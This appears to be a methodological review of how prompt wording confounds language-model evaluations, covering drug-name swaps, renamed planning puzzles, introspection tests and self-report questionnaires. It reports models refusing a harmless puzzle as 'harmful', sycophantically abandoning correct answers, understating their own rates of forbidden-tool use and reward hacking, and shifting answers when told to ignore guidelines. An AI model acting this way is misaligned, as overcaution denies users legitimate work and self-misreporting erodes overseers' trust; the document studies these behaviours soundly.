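Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, built a dataset called RABBITS by swapping generic and brand drug names in medical exam questions. Physicians removed questions that the swap had made inaccurate or ambiguous, leaving 726 from the MedQA and MedMCQA question sets. Changing generic names to brand names lowered accuracy by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7%.

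The larger models could match brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so unfamiliar synonyms can explain little of the drop. However, a model that can match two names may still fail to use their equivalence when answering a different question.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised some questions during training. They found overlapping text for 99% of MedQA's test questions in a large public training dataset, compared with 34% for MedMCQA. OLMo-1.7-7B, which trained only on that dataset, showed no drop in accuracy on MedQA and a drop of three percentage points on MedMCQA. They suggest that the greater overlap on MedQA explains the difference, perhaps because a model can recognise a memorised question despite a changed name. But OLMo answered only 31% of the MedQA questions correctly, which suggests it hadn't memorised the answers.

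A later study points to another explanation. Many generic names have endings that reveal the class of drug, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, found that models often treated invented drugs such as "dimicillin" as real antibiotics. To measure how much a real drug's ending contributes, they replaced its ending, its stem or both with nonsense, and calculated:

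affix score = (p(real ending only) − p(all nonsense)) ÷ (p(real name) − p(all nonsense))

Here p is the probability that the model chooses the right definition. With invented probabilities of 90% for ampicillin, 60% for dimicillin and 10% for a completely nonsensical name, the score is 50 ÷ 80, or about 63%. In multiple-choice tests on 653 real drugs, OLMo-3-7B relied mainly on the name's ending for 120 drugs and Qwen2.5-7B for 206. OLMo relied more on the ending for drugs that were rarer in its training data, according to *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) by Ai2, which develops OLMo.

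Even an exact synonym can change how much of the answer a question reveals. Changing "propranolol" to its brand name, Inderal, removes "-olol", the ending for beta blockers, which hints at the answer when the question asks what kind of drug it is. Losing such hints could explain part of the drop in RABBITS, though how much is unclear.

### Two explanations for a drop

If a model scores lower after renaming, it may have relied on the familiar words, so that its original score overstated its ability. The new words may instead have made the problem harder to understand, and the new score would then be too low.

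*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* gives a clear example of a language model relying on familiar words. The model had been trained to write plans, but it produced no valid ones for the renamed puzzle. It tended to ignore the new rules and write moves from ordinary Blocksworld, such as "put down object 1", which did not exist in the renamed puzzle.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that new words can cause difficulties of their own. It tested a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on the same puzzles under 15 different sets of names. The model solved 96% with the ordinary names, but between 5% and 47% with the replacements, depending on the words used. If the loss of familiar words were the only problem, the model should have done about equally badly with every replacement set.

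QwQ did worst with words that formed a coherent alternative story, such as gardening or a court case, and with pairs of opposites such as "plant" and "harvest". It did better with unrelated words. Adding random noise to its early processing of the names also improved its accuracy, perhaps by weakening their usual meanings. "Attack" and "pain" are therefore not meaningless names, because their usual meanings are wrong for the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld problems, saying that it would be harmful to do so.

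Random strings avoid misleading meanings, but they led QwQ to recognise the puzzle as Blocksworld. It then translated the strings back into ordinary moves and needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that QwQ's training data included some version of the renamed puzzle. A good score under meaningless names can therefore also mean that the model recognised the original puzzle.

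If a model can plan but can't interpret the new words, giving it a key that translates them should restore most of its score. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 such a key, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. They take this as evidence that it could not combine steps of reasoning. The result counts against the idea that the vocabulary was the only obstacle, but using a key while planning is an extra task.

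Renaming only some of the words shows how the effect builds up. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. An older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of them, respectively. With 25% of the names replaced, it solved only two fewer problems than with none replaced. That difference could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that the remaining familiar words still helped enough.

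Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. That fits both explanations, since a model would do worse whether it had relied on the familiar words or was confused by the new ones. The scoring may also have contributed. A plan failed if it contained any name from outside the renamed vocabulary, so a model that found the right moves but wrote "pick-up" once would get no credit.

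### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Researchers have also removed meaningful names from self-report questions. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, asked models to report a pattern in their activations without ever naming or describing it. The experiment had four steps:

1. A model read sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, and the researchers averaged its activations for each sentence at one layer.
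2. They chose a direction in the space of possible activations and calculated how far each sentence's activations pointed that way. In symbols, this is w · h, where w is the direction and h is the averaged activations.
3. They turned each result into a label, 0 or 1.
4. They showed the model a series of sentences with their labels, followed by a new sentence, and asked for its label.

One direction came from a probe they had trained to distinguish moral from immoral sentences using the model's activations. The others came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

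Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best with the moral direction, and better with directions that accounted for more of the variation in its activations, but it fell well short of what an ideal observer of those activations could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small subset of their internal activity, but they don't claim to have found an ability beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

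The labels 0 and 1 have no meaning by themselves, so this design avoids leading labels. But the examples can supply one. If most of the sentences labelled 1 describe cruelty, the model can infer that 1 means "immoral" and then judge the new sentence by its text, without needing any information about its own activations.

### The permuted-label test

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues tested whether this shortcut could explain the results. They kept the sentences but randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe, so it learned an arbitrary direction unrelated to morality. They then calculated new 0 and 1 labels from that direction and gave the model the same kind of examples as before.

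The shuffling affected only the choice of direction, so the labels in the prompt still accurately described the model's activations, and a model with full access to those activations could in principle have predicted every label. But accuracy fell close to the majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the more common label. Llama-3.1-70B and a Qwen model showed similar results.

For the directions from principal component analysis, Singh and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the model processes it in context. The classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, without any information from its later layers.

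Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning information about the model's internal state that is not available from the input alone. The classifiers lack such access but can match the model's score. When the labels were shuffled so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped, the model's success largely disappeared. These results undermine the original evidence for introspection, since ordinary learning from the text is enough to explain it.

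### What a defender can answer

The classifiers show that the labels were predictable from the text, but not that the model predicted them that way. A person could tell that it's raining by looking outside or by reading a weather report, and the existence of the report doesn't prove that they never looked outside. The model may therefore have the access the experiment was meant to detect, but the experiment doesn't provide evidence of it.

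A better reply is that a drop in performance with shuffled labels also has two explanations. The model may have relied on the meaning of the sentences, or the arbitrary direction may have been too hard to learn. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a few hundred examples may not be enough to identify one arbitrary direction, even for an observer who can see every activation. To check this, one could train a classifier on the full activations with the same examples. If it also performed near the baseline, we could conclude little about access from the model's failure.

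It may also be unreasonable to ask a model about an arbitrary direction. A person can report pain but not the combined activity of a random set of neurons, and the ability to report pain is still worth studying. A model might have access only to directions that play a role in its processing. Shuffling kept the model from using the text as a shortcut, but it may also have removed the kind of state that a model could report.

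Another experiment avoided this problem by training models to use arbitrary quantities. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes how Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, using random weights for features of things such as apartments and refrigerators. The weights never appeared in the training text, but the models' reports of them correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Reports from models without this training showed almost no correlation.

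The model couldn't have guessed those random weights from common sense, so this is much better evidence of self-knowledge. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned a fact about its preferences during training and later recalled it without examining how it makes decisions.

A defender can also point to experiments that, like concept injection, change the activations but not the text. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon et al., 2026) studied conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt stated, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Rome. The labels reflected how strongly each answer was present in the model's activations. When the researchers added a pattern for the false answer to the activations, the model's reports shifted even though the text was the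 same.

Singh and colleagues reply that the added pattern would also disrupt an ordinary calculation about Paris and Rome, so a changed report doesn't prove that the model was monitoring itself. Classifiers given only the input embeddings for the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the three possible labels with 50% to 57% accuracy, compared with 42% to 54% for the models.

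The same dispute applies to whether models can control their activations. Ji-An and colleagues asked models to move their activations toward a given label. The effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence than when the model wrote its own. A model that writes its own sentence can choose suitable words, which requires no access to its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) likewise concludes that earlier positive results don't rule out such superficial methods.

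*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem by having one model write sentences that are scored using another model's activations. The writer can't access those activations, so any success must come from the scores and text in the conversation. This setup is a useful baseline for a model that writes sentences to change its own activations. The study reports limited control.

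### How the robot's wording differs

The robot study's replacements were much milder than those in Mystery Blocksworld. "Proximity to obstacles" omitted any mention of the laser scanner but still described what the eight numbers measured. A closer equivalent would have been a name like "craves" or "channel 7".

Such names would also have disrupted the robot's task more than they disrupt a puzzle. The Mystery Blocksworld prompt includes every rule, so a solver can work out what "attack" does from its conditions and effects. A list of numbers called "channel 7" has no such rules, so Gemini would have had to infer from the changing values that they were distances, and might never have had enough data to do so. A drop in its identity score would then have been as ambiguous as a drop on the puzzles.

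An additional run with meaningless names could still be useful. If Gemini had called itself a machine even when every quantity was labeled only as a numbered channel, that would have shown that the descriptions were not necessary for that answer.

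## Asking about AI systems in general instead of "you"

An experimenter can also replace the word "you". "How often would you lie under pressure?" and "How often would a capable AI assistant lie under pressure?" describe the same situation, but only the first asks for a self-report. If a model answers both equally well, its answer about itself may contain nothing specific to it.

### Predictions checked against behaviour

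*Strangers to Themselves* tested this by comparing models' predictions with their measured behaviour. It covered nine evaluations and nine models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One evaluation measured sycophancy, in this case the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees:

1. A model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects.
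2. Whenever it was right, a simulated user insisted on another option. The researchers recorded how often the model gave in.
3. Separately, they described the situation and asked, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" change your answer?
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions track the differences between subjects perfectly and about 0 if they don't track them at all.

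They also subtracted the measured rate from the predicted one. A negative result means that the model understated how often the behaviour occurs.

| What the model saw | Whom the question was about | Correlation | Predicted minus measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description | "You" | +0.04 | −0.19 |
| A description | AI agents in general | +0.16 | −0.07 |
| Two descriptions, to pick the likelier | "You" | +0.22 | (no rate given) |
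| The exact test items | "You" | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 | −0.02 |

All of these correlations are weak. The other models' average measured behaviour predicted a model's behaviour much better (+0.53), without asking the model anything. The paired comparison in the third row may have done better than the direct question because it didn't require a model to report a specific rate for its own bad behaviour.

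### How much of the understatement disappeared

The understatement was worst on PropensityBench, which puts a model under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool. With "you" in the question, the models' predictions were 0.42 too low on average, and every model gave the same flat denial for every situation. The generic question raised the correlation from zero to +0.26, or from +0.06 to +0.43 with the exact test items. The models therefore had some idea of which situations make AI agents more likely to use a forbidden tool, but their answers didn't reflect this when the question was about themselves.

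On average, the generic question removed most of the understatement, from −0.19 to −0.07. Part of this improvement came from the reward hacking evaluation, where an overestimate offset underestimates elsewhere. In that evaluation, a model could choose an answer it believed to be wrong because it earned more points. Predictions from the "you" question were almost exactly right (−0.02), while those from the generic question were 0.31 too high. The simple average of the other eight evaluations improved only from −0.22 to −0.13, and on PropensityBench the generic predictions were still 0.35 too low.

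Asking about AI systems in general instead of "you" made the errors in the predicted rates less one-sided, but their average size rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27.

The label used for the behaviour could matter as much as the word "you". When the researchers added an explanation that described reward hacking as picking the wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. The explanation also included other details, so the label may not have been the only cause.

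### A different question, not just a less biased one

When asked what "you" would do, models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and answered exactly zero. This may be a reasonable answer to "would you", but it is a poor forecast. Models were more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In a follow-up with six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI assistants in general.

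The original generic question also differed from the "you" question in other ways. It had an extra introduction and asked about "100 capable AI agents", while the description of the situation still said "you". In the follow-up, the researchers varied the description and the final question separately, which gave these correlations:

| | Final question about "you" | Final question about AI assistants |
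|---|---|---|
| Situation described with "you" | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Situation described without "you" | +0.07 | +0.06 |

Changing only the subject of the final question, from "you" to AI systems in general, was enough to reproduce the generic question's advantage. Removing "you" from the description as well eliminated the advantage by lowering the generic score. The researchers consider this version a worse prompt rather than a purer one. An experimenter who had tested only this version would have concluded that the subject of the question made no difference.

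### Observers who guess as well as the subject

The generic question's success suggests that models have some information about AI assistants in general, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge. To test for self-knowledge, the researchers compared each model's predictions, made from the exact test items, with the behaviour of every model. The predictions correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models. If the models had much self-knowledge, the first correlation should have been clearly higher than the second.

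Other models also did well as observers. The average of their predictions about themselves correlated at +0.35 with the target model's behaviour, compared with +0.24 for its own predictions. This comparison favours the group, because averaging reduces random error. In a fairer test, a model and Claude Sonnet 4 each received the same record of the model's past behaviour. Claude predicted the model's behaviour in new situations better (+0.28) than the model did (+0.19).

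Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* describes a similar control used with people. Participants memorised words chosen to influence their answers to later questions, then judged which words had affected them. Outside observers guessed which words would have an effect. The observers' guesses closely matched the participants' judgements, but not the words' actual effects. Both groups seemed to rely on the same common ideas about what influences people.

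Without observers for comparison, a correlation of +0.24 could be mistaken for modest self-knowledge. In both cases, an outsider did as well as the subject. The parallel isn't exact, because Nisbett and Wilson's participants and observers were both wrong, whereas the models' predictions were somewhat accurate.

If models barely differ on a task, it means little that a model predicts its own results no better than an outsider does. Models largely agree on which academic subjects are hard, so a model can predict its own scores well from general knowledge. They differ much more in two evaluations that use a simulated airline agent, one on breaking company policy and one on passing customers to a human. When models saw the opening of each task, answers to the "you" question correlated better with their actual behavior than answers to the generic one (+0.11 against −0.09, and +0.22 against +0.02).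 This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behavior about as well or better (+0.24 and +0.21). Each correlation also rests on only seven tasks per model.

These results concern tendencies across many situations, so they don't contradict experiments such as Lindsey's, in which a model sometimes detects a change in its current activations.

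### What models say for a person but not for themselves

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers about themselves with the answers the models gave as a typical person. They first reanalysed data from an earlier study in which 50 models answered 1,411 items from human psychological questionnaires, and found that the differences between models fell into two groups. One concerned distress, loss of control, personal flaws and risky ambitions such as gaining power. The other concerned warmth, happiness, imagination and a sense of meaning.

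Because the pattern came from exploring old data, they tested it with new wordings. They built a distress scale and a warmth scale of 24 items each and wrote every item in three forms:

| Form | Example from the distress scale | Example from the warmth scale |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Unable to relax" | "It doesn't take much to evoke a happy response in me" |
| Paraphrase | "I find it hard to relax" | "Even little things can make me happy" |
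| New item on the same theme | "My body often stays wound up even when nothing is wrong" | "I often catch myself smiling for no particular reason" |

They gave all three forms to 41 models, with each item in a separate conversation. Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 across forms, compared with 0.27 for scores on different scales. Scores on the original items also correlated at 0.93 with those from eight months earlier. The two groups therefore don't depend on particular sentences.

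Results for single items were much less stable. For each item, Plisiecki and colleagues measured how much more the models differed when answering as themselves than when answering as a person. The correlation between this measure and its value in the earlier study was 0.54 for the same sentences, 0.39 for paraphrases and 0.11 for new items on the same theme. A result from one carefully chosen wording may therefore apply only to that wording, but averaging over 24 items largely avoids the problem.

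Rewording items on the warmth scale to describe functions instead of experiences, with phrases such as "I process", did damage the scale, because the reworded items no longer measured the same thing as the rest. Such generic wording is tempting because it sounds more appropriate for a machine.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models with the lowest distress scores agreed with distress items at an average of 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. In the highest-scoring quarter, the average barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.58. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that training suppresses first-person claims that the low-scoring models readily make for others.

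However, accuracy could explain part of the gap. One distress item is "My heart pounds or races", which is sometimes true of people and never true of a language model. A model that agrees with it for a person and disagrees for itself is right both times, so its answers can differ without any suppression. Asking about another AI system instead of a person, as *Strangers to Themselves* did, would remove this difference.

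Plisiecki and colleagues then gave a final version of the questionnaire to 206 open-weight models. These included 67 pairs, each consisting of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the assistant its developer trained from it. Warmth scores rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. This is good evidence that training as an assistant usually adds a warm self-description.

The evidence on suppression is more mixed. Distress scores rose by 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an extreme case, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.08, while the gap between its answers for a person and for itself grew from −0.02 to +0.37. But across the sample, the median gap was smaller among assistants (0.04) than among base models (0.08). Larger assistants tended to have lower distress scores (correlation −0.42), while base models showed no such pattern.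 This finding was post hoc. Training therefore seems to suppress these claims in some models, especially larger ones, but not in assistants generally.

Format also confounds the comparison of base models with assistants. The assistants received the questions as chat messages, while the base models received plain text and software restricted their answers to the numbers on the scale. Either the format or the training could therefore have affected the scores.

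### Five ways to ask the same thing

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) separated the effect of the format from that of the training. The main test used OLMo 2 1B, because Ai2 has published versions from many stages of its training. The paper also tested two versions of an older model, Pythia. All of these models are small (410 million to 1.4 billion parameters), so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

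Šekrst took ten statements, such as "I am conscious" and "I have feelings", and presented each in five forms. For every version of the model, a program sorted 25 replies to each form of each statement by keywords such as "no" and "I am not". The table shows how often the replies contained a denial.

| Frame | What the model received | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question alone | 41.2% | 58.8% |
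| Negated | "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever", then the question | 53.6% | 92.0% |
| Fiction | A story in which someone asks a chatbot the question | 53.6% | 35.6% |
| Third person | The start of a report on how "the model" replied | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| Quotation | The statement in quotation marks, followed by "was generated by" | 10.4% | 2.4% |

The difference between the highest and lowest denial rates across frames was 0.4 percentage points before any training, 43.2 in the base model and 89.6 in the finished assistant. Training therefore made the model's answers depend more on the frame. If the assistant had learned a stable view of itself, the difference should have narrowed.

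Much of the 89.6-point difference is unsurprising, though, because the question in the quotation frame is about where a sentence came from, which gives a model little reason to deny anything. The plain and negated frames are a fairer comparison, since both contain the same question, and their denial rates differ by 33.2 points.

Šekrst interprets the 92% as compliance with the prompt, and argues that a speaker with access to its own states would reject a false statement about them. But if the model has no inner life, the statement in the prompt is true, and agreeing with it is correct. The assistant's very different answers to the same question are better evidence of compliance. The assistant also gave in to pressure in the opposite direction. It said no in 23 of 25 replies when asked simply whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and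 answer plainly. Even a demand for a one-word answer without hedging, which contains no hint about consciousness, raised the number of yeses from 2 to 9.

Šekrst's counts of the phrase "as an AI language model" in training data help explain where the denials come from. The phrase never appears in the 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Pythia's training text. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection similar to the one used for OLMo's base model, but about 2,660 times per billion in the example dialogues that Ai2 used to turn that model into an assistant. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that models learn their generic self-descriptions from text about AI assistants, mainly in the first stage of training. Šekrst's counts suggest that stock phrases of denial come from the later dialogues instead.

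### The part of the prompt nobody types

Chat software adds hidden markers to a conversation to show the model whose turn it is. To measure their effect, Šekrst gave the finished assistant the same prompts as plain text, without the markers.

| Replies from the finished assistant | With chat format | Without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, plain frame | 58.8% | 36.0% |
| Denial, negated frame | 92.0% | 48.8% |
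| Affirmation, plain frame | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| Calls itself an AI, all frames | 33.8% | 5.2% |

Without the markers, the assistant answered much more like the base model. Šekrst concludes that the chat format changed the answers more than any deliberate rewording of the question. One comparison supports this. Removing the format lowered denials in the negated frame by 43.2 points, more than the 33.2-point difference between the plain and negated frames. But the format changed denials in the plain frame by only 22.8 points, and denials varied by 89.6 points across the five frames. Plain text is also unfamiliar to a model trained on chats, which may account for some of the change.

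The format also affected how much the wording mattered. Telling the model that it had no inner life raised the denial rate by 33.2 points with the markers and by 12.8 points without them. An experimenter who compares two wordings in a chat is therefore measuring how the model responds as an assistant, and it might respond differently outside that role.

A prompt without loaded words still frames the question. "Are you conscious?" assumes nothing about the answer, but training has linked the chat setting to particular ways for the model to describe itself. Replacing "you" with "a capable AI assistant", or avoiding talk of consciousness as Berg and colleagues tried to do in their opening prompt, does not change that setting. In the robot study, Gemini's training as a chat assistant is one possible reason it might call itself a machine regardless of the data it received.

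## How the wording is reported and how it can be checked

Readers can check a prompt for cues only if the researchers publish it. Several documents describe the robot experiment, and they differ greatly in how much of its wording they include.

### Four accounts of one prompt

| Document | What it contains about the wording | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the paper (May 2025) | A statement that the language was "deliberately non-robotic" | The words themselves |
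| Thesis (September 2025) | The five replacements, the main prompt and the four rubrics | The altered prompts for tests that withheld data |
| Revised paper (2026) | The five replacements and a summary of the prompt | The full prompt and the rubrics |
| Code repository | The full prompt and rubrics, according to the revised paper | A fixed version that readers can cite |

With only the first version, a reader has to trust that the wording was neutral. The list of replacements is much better because a reader can judge whether "proximity to obstacles" is a fair substitute for "LiDAR". But the list covers only the words the researchers noticed and removed, and any remaining cues are in the rest of the prompt.

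The full prompt shows that the word "camera" remained. It also differs from the summary in the revised paper, where Dellibarda Varela and colleagues write that the prompt required the model "to operate autonomously". That sounds like a rule about behaviour, but the actual line, "You are an autonomous entity", describes what the model is.

The full text of a prompt can also show that suspected wording wasn't in it. The revised paper gives "a robot, a car or a human being" as examples of an identity answer, so a reader might suspect that the model saw them too, but the prompt in the thesis doesn't include them.

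Readers need the full rubrics to notice that they reward device names missing from the prompt. The rubrics also mislabel the model's answer as a "Movement description" in the judge's instructions for scoring dimensions. The judge could probably tell that three numbers were dimensions, so the mistake may have done no harm, but a summary of the scoring method would not have revealed it.

Some questions can be answered only by reading the code. Dellibarda Varela writes that the prompt was "slightly modified" for the tests that withheld data, but the thesis doesn't include the modified versions. It's also unclear whether the model saw field names such as "IMU". According to the revised paper, the model received "the JSON object containing all the sensory data", including angular velocity, but the prompt in the thesis has no slot for angular velocity. Either a program dropped this value, or the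 model received the whole record, probably with its field names.

The repository link leads to the project's main branch, which its owners can change at any time, so a reader who follows it later may find a different prompt from the one that produced the results. Including the prompt in an appendix or linking to a fixed version would prevent this.

### What the main studies provide

Readers can look for cues in a published prompt, but measuring the effect of those cues requires testing a second wording. Checking whether the model's answers are accurate also requires trials where the correct answer is known, including some where the expected answer is false.

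| Study | Exact wording | Comparison wording | Trials with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Main prompt, in the thesis | None reported | Only trials where "robot" is true |
| Szeider | Tool descriptions and replies | Loaded and plain descriptions | None for distress |
| Berg and colleagues | Opening prompts and final question | Five versions and three controls | None for experience |
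| Lindsey | Explanation and question | A question that doesn't mention injection | With and without an injection |
| Mystery Blocksworld | Full prompt | Ordinary and renamed puzzles | Every plan is right or wrong |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | Questions about behaviour | "You" and AI agents in general | Measured behaviour |

Neither Szeider nor Berg and colleagues could have included cases with known answers, because nobody can check whether a model is in distress or has experiences. The researchers in the robot study could have, because they knew what had collected their data and could have collected more with something that wasn't a robot.

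Four checks would fill most of these gaps. The first two need no new sensor data.

### Giving the prompt to a model without the data

An experimenter can give a model the prompt with no sensor readings and ask what the "being" is. If the model often guesses "robot", the guess must come from the wording or from the model's default tendencies. The robot prompt suits this test because it already includes instructions not to worry about missing data and not to answer "unknown".

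The check could work as follows:

1. Start a new conversation with the model from the main experiment, leave the data slots empty and include no summary of earlier answers.
2. Repeat this 100 times at the temperature used in the experiment, and count how often the model describes a machine, an animal, a person or something else.
3. Do the same with a minimal prompt that contains only the opening sentence and the question about identity.
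4. Add the suspected cues to the minimal prompt one at a time.

The minimal prompt is necessary because a chat assistant may call itself a machine whatever the prompt contains. Suppose the model describes a machine in 30% of replies to the minimal prompt and 70% of replies to the full one. The extra wording then multiplies the odds by about 5.4, from 3:7 to 7:3. These shares only approximate probabilities, and with 100 replies the 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

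Step 4 adds cues instead of removing them because overlapping cues can hide one another's effects.

A useful variation is to show the model the prompt as a document and ask who or what it was written for. The answer then depends less on the model's habits of describing itself. Researchers can also ask people the same question to see whether the cues are obvious to them too.

The check can miss cues that work only in combination with data. For example, "linear acceleration" means little until a reading of about 10 m/s² appears next to it. The check can also exaggerate a problem, because a model that guesses "robot" with no evidence might abandon that guess after seeing the readings. A high share of "robot" guesses therefore shows that the prompt is leading, but not that it determined the final result.

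### Rating the wording for leading content

People who interview other people have a similar problem, and some audit their questions for it. *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions* (Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey, 2022) presents a "cleanness rating" for this purpose. A clean question leaves the content of the answer to the interviewee instead of supplying part of it, as a leading question does.

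In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) use a version of this rating to audit AI systems that interview people about their work. A judge model reads the transcript and scores a question from 1 to 5. The examples in this table are invented to fit the robot experiment.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: strongly leading | Suggests a specific answer, and the reply may not be independent | "Your LiDAR shows a wall. What are you?" The model replies, "A robot with LiDAR." |
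| 2: mildly leading | Suggests a direction, but the reply shows no sign of following it | The same question, but the model replies, "A bat." |
| 3: contextually clean | Introduces the topic with little extra content | "Here are distances to nearby objects. What are you?" |
| 4: clean repeat | Repeats or extends what the interviewee said | "You said you were moving. How are you moving?" |
| 5: classically clean | Uses only the interviewee's content or universal concepts | "What kind of moving is that?" |

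The difference between scores 1 and 2 depends partly on the reply. This makes sense in an audit of finished interviews, but it would be a weakness in an audit of a prompt because the result would affect the rating of the prompt's wording, so raters should score the prompt before they see any answers.

They should also score every sentence, not just the final question. In the robot prompt, the phrase "What type of individual you are" contains few cues, and most of the cues are in the surrounding instructions.

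Ratings of this kind are moderately reliable. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), three people with qualitative research experience rated interview excerpts. Their agreement on leading questions was 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A judge model's agreement with the median human rating was 0.70. The model therefore seems good enough for a first pass, although nobody has shown that it does as well on descriptions of sensor data.

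Agreement was lower (0.48) when Anugraha and colleagues asked five experts to rate whole interviews for cleanness. Raters may find it harder to agree on an overall rating of a long text than on a rating of one excerpt, which is another reason to score a prompt sentence by sentence.

The same experts compared two AI interviewers, SparkMe and MimiTalk. MimiTalk scored higher for cleanness (4.20 against 3.75 out of 5) but lower for the quality of its follow-up questions (2.70 against 3.85). The difference in cleanness could easily be due to chance, so the comparison is at most a hint that cleaner questions elicit less information. The possibility still matters for generic substitution, because a phrase such as "sources of information" can be clean just because it conveys almost nothing about sensors.

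Raters could guard against this by also scoring how clear each phrase is, and a good replacement should score well on both measures. *InterviewPlayground* includes a separate rating for unclear questions, on which human agreement was 0.62.

Raters can find only the cues they recognise, so at least one of them should know robot software. The test without data can detect a cue that no rater noticed, and the ratings help to identify the phrase responsible.

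### Using several paraphrases

A result from one wording may not hold for another. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three versions of the question. They collected 100 replies to each version, and another model extracted five keywords from each reply. The table shows how often some of the keywords appeared.

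| Model and keyword | "Any topic you like" | "If you could select anything" | "If given complete freedom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, "consciousness" | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4, "consciousness" | Not in the top ten | 74 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, "AI" | Not in the top ten | 78 | 39 |

The first version differs in meaning from the other two. It invites the model to talk about anything, while they ask what it would "most like" to talk about or work on. Tagliabue and Dung point out that asking what a model would "like" is different from asking what it would "most like". The last two versions are much closer in meaning. Switching between them barely changed the count for Sonnet 4 but halved it for Sonnet 3.7. An experimenter who tried these two versions only on Sonnet 4 might wrongly conclude that the choice didn't matter.

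In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-item questionnaire about well-being, after replacing items that seemed too specific to humans. For example, "I enjoy personal and mutual conversations with family members and friends" became "I value engaging in mutual and thoughtful exchanges with others".

This generic substitution changes more than the reference to family and friends. "Enjoy" describes a feeling, but "value" can describe a judgement made without any feeling, so a model might have good reasons to deny enjoying something and still affirm valuing it. Tagliabue and Dung report results only for the adapted questionnaire, so the effect of these changes is unknown.

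They tested the effect of adding five kinds of irrelevant material to the prompt. Three were formatting instructions: put the reply in a code block, end every sentence with a mathematical symbol, or put a flower emoji after every word. The fourth asked the model to rate a fictional dialogue before answering, and the fifth told it to assume that it disliked cats. Each model completed the questionnaire about 20 times per condition, with every item in a separate conversation.

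| Model | Average score with nothing added (standard deviation) | Lowest average with an addition | Highest average with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 177.7 (4.8) | 194.1 (symbols) | 204.0 (code block) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170.3 (3.9) | 172.2 (symbols) | 202.2 (dialogue) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210.0 (6.8) | 194.4 (symbols) | 253.1 (dialogue) |
| Hermes 3 70B | 160.7 (9.1) | 154.7 (cats) | 182.9 (flowers) |

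Repeating the same prompt would have made these scores look much more precise than they were. Opus 4's totals usually varied by about five points from one run to the next, but asking for a code block raised the average by 26 points. Repeated runs measure the randomness in a model's answers to one prompt, but not how much the answers depend on that prompt.

The questionnaire also shows a limit of Plisiecki and colleagues' method of averaging over many items. Averaging helps when the quirks of different items cancel out, but an instruction that accompanies every item can push all the answers in the same direction. In the robot study, every record came with the same instructions, so averaging 657 scores could not remove their effect.

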